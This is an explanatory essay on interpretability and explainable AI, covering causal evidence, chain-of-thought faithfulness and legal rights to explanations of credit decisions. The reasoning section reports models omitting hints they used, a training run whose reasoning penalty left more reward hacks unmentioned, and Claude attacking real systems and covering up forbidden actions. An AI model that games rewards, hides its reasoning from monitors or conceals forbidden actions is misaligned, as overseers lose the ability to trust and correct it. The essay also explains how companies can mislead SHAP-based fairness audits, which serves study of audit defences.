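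Benchmarks suggest that popular tools still have trouble finding the right internal variables. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) tested methods for locating circuits and for locating variables with a known causal role. The best method for locating variables was trained on labelled examples of the variable. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better on this task than the model's ordinary neurons.

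### What each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals into three levels: associations between activations and behaviour, average effects of interventions on activations, and counterfactuals about single cases. It argues that researchers often make claims at a higher level than their evidence.

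Their main example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations | Information about refusal is readable in that layer | Whether the layer computes refusal, or the model uses the information |
| Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | The edit affects refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of attack |
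| The same edit would have stopped one particular harmful answer | The edit would have worked in that case | Whether it works on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues cite research in which each kind of overreaching claim turned out to be wrong. A probe can detect a concept accurately even though pushing the activations along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. A circuit can account for a behaviour on the test prompts but fail on slightly different ones. Automatic descriptions of a model's features are scored on how well they predict when a feature is active, and they can score highly even on random structure.

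They also say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without specially controlled data, which seems too pessimistic for edits to activations. Anyone with access to the model can run the same prompt again with the edit, keep the random choices fixed, and compare the replies. It is harder to know what the edit means. A researcher may want to know whether a reply would have changed if the model had represented the customer's mood differently, but if mood and topic are mixed together in the activations, the edit may change both.

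Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some way. A proof shows that the method recovers whatever varied between the paired texts. But if mood and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't separate them, and the proof guarantees only that it recovers a mixture of the two.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is itself an output, and the computation behind the answer could differ from the one the text describes.

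Researchers check this with two kinds of test. In a hint test, they ask a question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor prefers answer B. Among the cases where the hint changed the answer to B, they count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changed 50 answers and the reasoning mentioned it in 20 of those cases, the score is 40%. Since models choose their words partly at random, researchers also have to check how often the answer changes to B without a hint.

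In an editing test, researchers cut a model's written reasoning short or insert a mistake, then let the model continue from there. If the answer changes, the text influences it, though factors the text doesn't mention may also influence it. If the answer stays the same, the text may have been irrelevant, or the model may have corrected the mistake.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model has less need to write out its reasoning, the text it does write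 is less reliable evidence of what led to the answer.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analysed a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

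The passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) also reports that signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80. In that case, a monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a big improvement while shortcuts became more common and more often went unmentioned.

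In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Written reasoning can still be good evidence. In Google's run, the written reasoning mentioned most of the shortcuts even at the end. But the share mentioned is specific to one model at one stage of training and may not hold for a later version.

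### Do explanations have to be causal?

Joshi and colleagues think researchers should state exactly which causal quantity they are measuring and which other explanations would fit the same evidence. Karimi goes further and argues that every question in explainable AI is a question about a causal model. The paper sets out to prove that knowing the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for accurate and complete answers to six kinds of question about data, models and decisions.

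Much of this follows from the definitions, because Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches what the true causal model predicts. The distinction between a causal model of the world and one of the network is more useful. The causal model of the world is usually unknown, but the network's is available to anyone who has the weights, and Karimi calls mechanistic interpretability a prime example of successful causal discovery. But nobody can understand a list of billions of small causal steps, so researchers have to group them into larger ones, which means choosing between C and D again.

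Afroogh and colleagues would abandon attempts to explain black boxes after the fact. They argue that if a simpler model used to explain the original matched it completely, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no such explanation. So either the simpler model is unfaithful, or nobody knows whether it is faithful. They propose that experts certify a system's performance by checking its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about its internals. They would reserve the study of internals for technical purposes.

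Their dilemma applies to explanations that try to replace the whole model. It is a weaker objection to partial explanations, such as a proof that having a guarantor is enough for approval, which can be faithful without explaining the rest of the model. Checking predictions against outcomes also has the weakness of any behavioural test, since 10,000 successful cases don't show how the model would handle a code that none of them contained.

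Purely behavioural measures are enough for many purposes, though. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, argue strongly for causal methods but accept that statistical ones may be enough when there is a single goal and only a limited set of changes to consider. For example, developers can make a classifier's decisions independent of a sensitive characteristic in a fixed dataset without a causal model. They think statistical methods are no longer enough once the system has to meet several goals together, because developers then have to separate stable relationships from accidental ones.

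A lender who wants to know whether a higher salary can ever turn an approval into a refusal doesn't need to choose between C and D either. The steps matter more when the question is about untested inputs, or about why a model did something it shouldn't have.

### Partial tools

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that their team at Google DeepMind has shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and now measures its progress by empirical results. Joshi and colleagues don't object to this shift, but they think causal theory can help predict when success on a test task will carry over to other situations.

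Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey says the team originally aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what was going on inside the model when it acted.

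Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have proved more practical, and Anthropic uses them in monitors for its deployed models. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one of these partial tools, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It averages the slopes that connect a layer's activations to later ones over many positions in many texts. Some positions have very noisy slopes that spoil the average, so an improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations into clusters, fits each cluster separately, and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. It also filters spurious words out of the readout.

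In tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did, although this result is preliminary. A concept that appears in the readout is a good candidate for a step in the computation. To find out whether the model used it, a researcher still has to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

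## Can an auditor or a court rely on these scores?

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The dispute led the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), on what people can demand to know about automated decisions.

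The ruling interprets the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The Court held that this right entitles them to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and show which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court added that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but left that decision to the Austrian court.

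The Austrian court's expert had recommended giving the customer much more, including the formula, the value of each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule. Those scores would have been a test of faithfulness, because a false account of the rule would probably fail to reproduce them. The Court of Justice did not make this much disclosure a general requirement. If a company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see.

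### What other laws require

| Law | What people can obtain | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A clear explanation of a credit assessment that involved automated processing, including its logic and risks | 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, but see below |
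| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for a credit refusal | Already in force |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | An explanation of consequential decisions | 1 January 2027 |

The start date of Article 86 is open to argument. In June 2026 the Council of the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, it kept the general start date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only certain duties and types of system. The original proposal, quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), postponed three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it was not postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A company could therefore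 argue that nobody can use the right in Article 86 until 2 December 2027.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues that Article 86 does not cover credit scoring. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and the Consumer Credit Directive provides it.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 2022 and 2023 to mean that lenders can't plead that their model is too complex to explain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons remains.

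None of these laws prescribes a metric or a minimum score. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the US act, expressly leaves the method open and gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants.

### The main factors

The choice between those two methods can change the main reason for a refusal. The earlier applicant had a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000, and the lender's score was salary + 5 × balance − 225,000. Suppose the two comparison groups have these averages:

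| Comparison group | Average salary | Average balance | Points lost on salary | Points lost on balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just qualified | 78,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 25,000 |
| All applicants | 100,000 | 26,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |

The main reason is the balance in the first comparison and the salary in the second. For a linear score like this one, the points lost equal the marginal SHAP scores with the sign reversed, if both use the same comparison group. Two lenders could therefore use the same formula, compute SHAP correctly, and give the same person different main reasons.

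An exact, nonzero marginal SHAP score justifies listing a feature among the data used, but a nonzero conditional SHAP score doesn't. A score of zero in either version doesn't justify leaving a feature off the list.

A list of main factors also describes only the current model, because retraining can reorder correlated features. And a feature on the list may be a suppressor variable, with no connection to repayment.

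### A change that would have altered the result

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that SHAP scores are a poor guide to what would have changed a decision. Running the model on altered data is a direct way to find out. The refused applicant would have got the loan with a balance of 30,000, or with a salary of 100,000 and an unchanged balance.

Both statements are true of the program and seem to be what the Court of Justice had in mind. However, if a higher salary also increases savings, the applicant needs a smaller raise than the one in the second statement.

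### Grounds for contesting a decision

A person who contests a decision wants to show that it was wrong, which is different from learning how to get a better decision next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common explanation methods give little help in showing that a decision was wrong. Suppose an applicant learns that one more dollar of income would have led to approval. If people that similar should get the same decision, the model made a mistake in one of the two cases. But the mistake could be approving the person with the higher income, in which case the refusal was right.

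Similar theorems hold for LIME and Anchors. If an explanation conflicts with a correct human intuition, this shows at most that the model is wrong on some input close to the applicant's. Most models are wrong on some inputs, so the conflict is weak evidence about one decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence. The simplest is a mistake in the data. If the bank had recorded a balance of 25,000 when the applicant had 30,000, rerunning the model with the correct balance would turn the refusal into an approval. Another is relevant information the model didn't use, such as a student's handwritten drafts in a dispute over cheating.

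The third is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve. Whichever decision the applicant's data justify, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This doesn't mean that a particular refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is justified, all 70 refusals are right. The split does show that the result depended on a somewhat arbitrary choice of model, which seems a good reason for a person to review the case.

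Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more positive about explanations because they think contestability requires only enough evidence to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision. An explanation such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an ..." could be enough to start one. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside and consider only errors in prediction, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

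Even in discrimination cases, a counterfactual may need support from other facts. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an applicant for low-skill service jobs who had bipolar disorder and did badly on personality tests. To build a case, he needed to show that the employer would have interviewed him if he had scored better. He also needed evidence that his illness had caused the low score and had little bearing on his ability to do the job.

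Companies also have an incentive to reveal only harmless counterfactuals. A model might still reject a woman of colour if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking each characteristic separately would miss this. Ten yes/no characteristics give 1,023 combinations of changes to check, and the person affected doesn't know which ones the company left out. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend nearly the same thing.

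### Is a technical explanation the wrong thing to ask for?

Górski thinks that technical explanations of credit decisions mostly create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but customers learn nothing they can use. Even the source code and all the weights would not help most people. Judges explain a ruling by giving the facts, the relevant law, and an argument that connects them to the decision, and nobody expects them to describe which neurons fired. Górski wants lenders to explain their decisions the same way.

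Górski suggests that language models could eventually write justifications from the facts of the case and the output of explanation methods, supported by logical rules. This would make explanations easier to understand, but any errors in the scores would carry over into the justifications, and a justification can be persuasive without being faithful. A lender could cite an applicant's low savings when the model had responded to their postcode. The savings might even be a good reason for refusal, but the Court of Justice requires an account of the principles "actually applied".

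Other legal scholars are also sceptical. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues conclude that each field of law requires different properties from an explanation, and that current methods fall short, especially on correctness and confidence estimates. A later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research that tries to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that most explainability research aims at technical metrics rather than legal compliance.

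*An Uninterpretable Right* argues more broadly that explanation rights are reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning don't match. This mismatch is a serious problem for an explanation presented as the model's reasons. It matters much less for a statement such as "a balance of 30,000 would have led to approval", which a court can check by running the model.

### How a company can mislead an audit

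Scores are hard to interpret even when they are honest, and in an audit, the company may also want them to look a certain way.

The early demonstrations against LIME and SHAP used the attack that Kumar and colleagues describe, in which a discriminatory model behaves fairly on artificial inputs. Later work showed that a company can mislead an auditor without changing the model. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Laberge and colleagues, who reduced the apparent importance of race by 90% by influencing which rows of data SHAP used for comparison. This let a biased model pass a fairness audit.

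Auditors have several defences, and most of them require access to the model and data:

- They can draw the comparison sample themselves from complete records, and choose the method and settings before seeing any results.
- They can use tests that rely only on real cases, such as Rawal and colleagues' AXE.
- They can change a protected feature in real records and count how many decisions change. The altered records are themselves artificial, so the auditors should also compare real applicants who differ mainly in that feature.
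- They can rerun past decisions to check that the company has given them the model it really uses. If 1,000 randomly chosen decisions all match, the auditors can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the decisions in the records would not.

An auditor who receives only SHAP scores can do none of this. On their own, even carefully computed scores are weak evidence of fairness.

### Who should have access?

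Regulators already have some of the necessary powers. The GDPR entitles data protection authorities to all the information they need for their work, and the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities a way to obtain a system's source code. Courts can also see protected information under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, which overrides national laws that, as a general rule, let trade secrets block access. By contrast, Górski notes that US courts accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, when the decision had a separate rationale.

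The organisation that has to explain a decision may not have the evidence either. Jankov and Piernot (2026) point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that several organisations can contribute to one automated decision. The phone company refused the Austrian customer, for example, but the credit agency calculated her score. A right to question the phone company is of little use if only the agency can reconstruct the calculation.

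Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that wider access has drawbacks, since letting individuals query a model could expose proprietary information and training many equally good models for comparison is a burden. But they argue that without this evidence the right to contest a decision could become meaningless, and that a company unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. The drawbacks are easier to limit when a regulator or a court's expert does the testing. An expert with the full model can also try to certify by formal proof that, for instance, a higher salary never turns an approval into a refusal.

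### Supervisors and standards bodies

Financial supervisors have not settled on a preferred measure. Górski, citing Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, argues that explanation methods give only a limited view of how an algorithm reaches its conclusions. *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, suggests that supervisors could accept complex models with limited explainability if the models perform better and the bank adds adequate safeguards. Under that approach, a low explainability score would not by itself rule out a model.

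The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published four principles for explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand them, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for. The third principle is close to faithfulness, but the institute set no threshold for it.

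The European Commission proposed tying the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules to the availability of harmonised standards, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope. Standards could make audits more comparable by fixing the reference data, the version of SHAP and the tests to run. Researchers comparing methods against the Act still have to rely partly on judgement. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) matched the Act's duties to properties of explanation methods, but began with a qualitative assessment because no general metrics for those properties exist.
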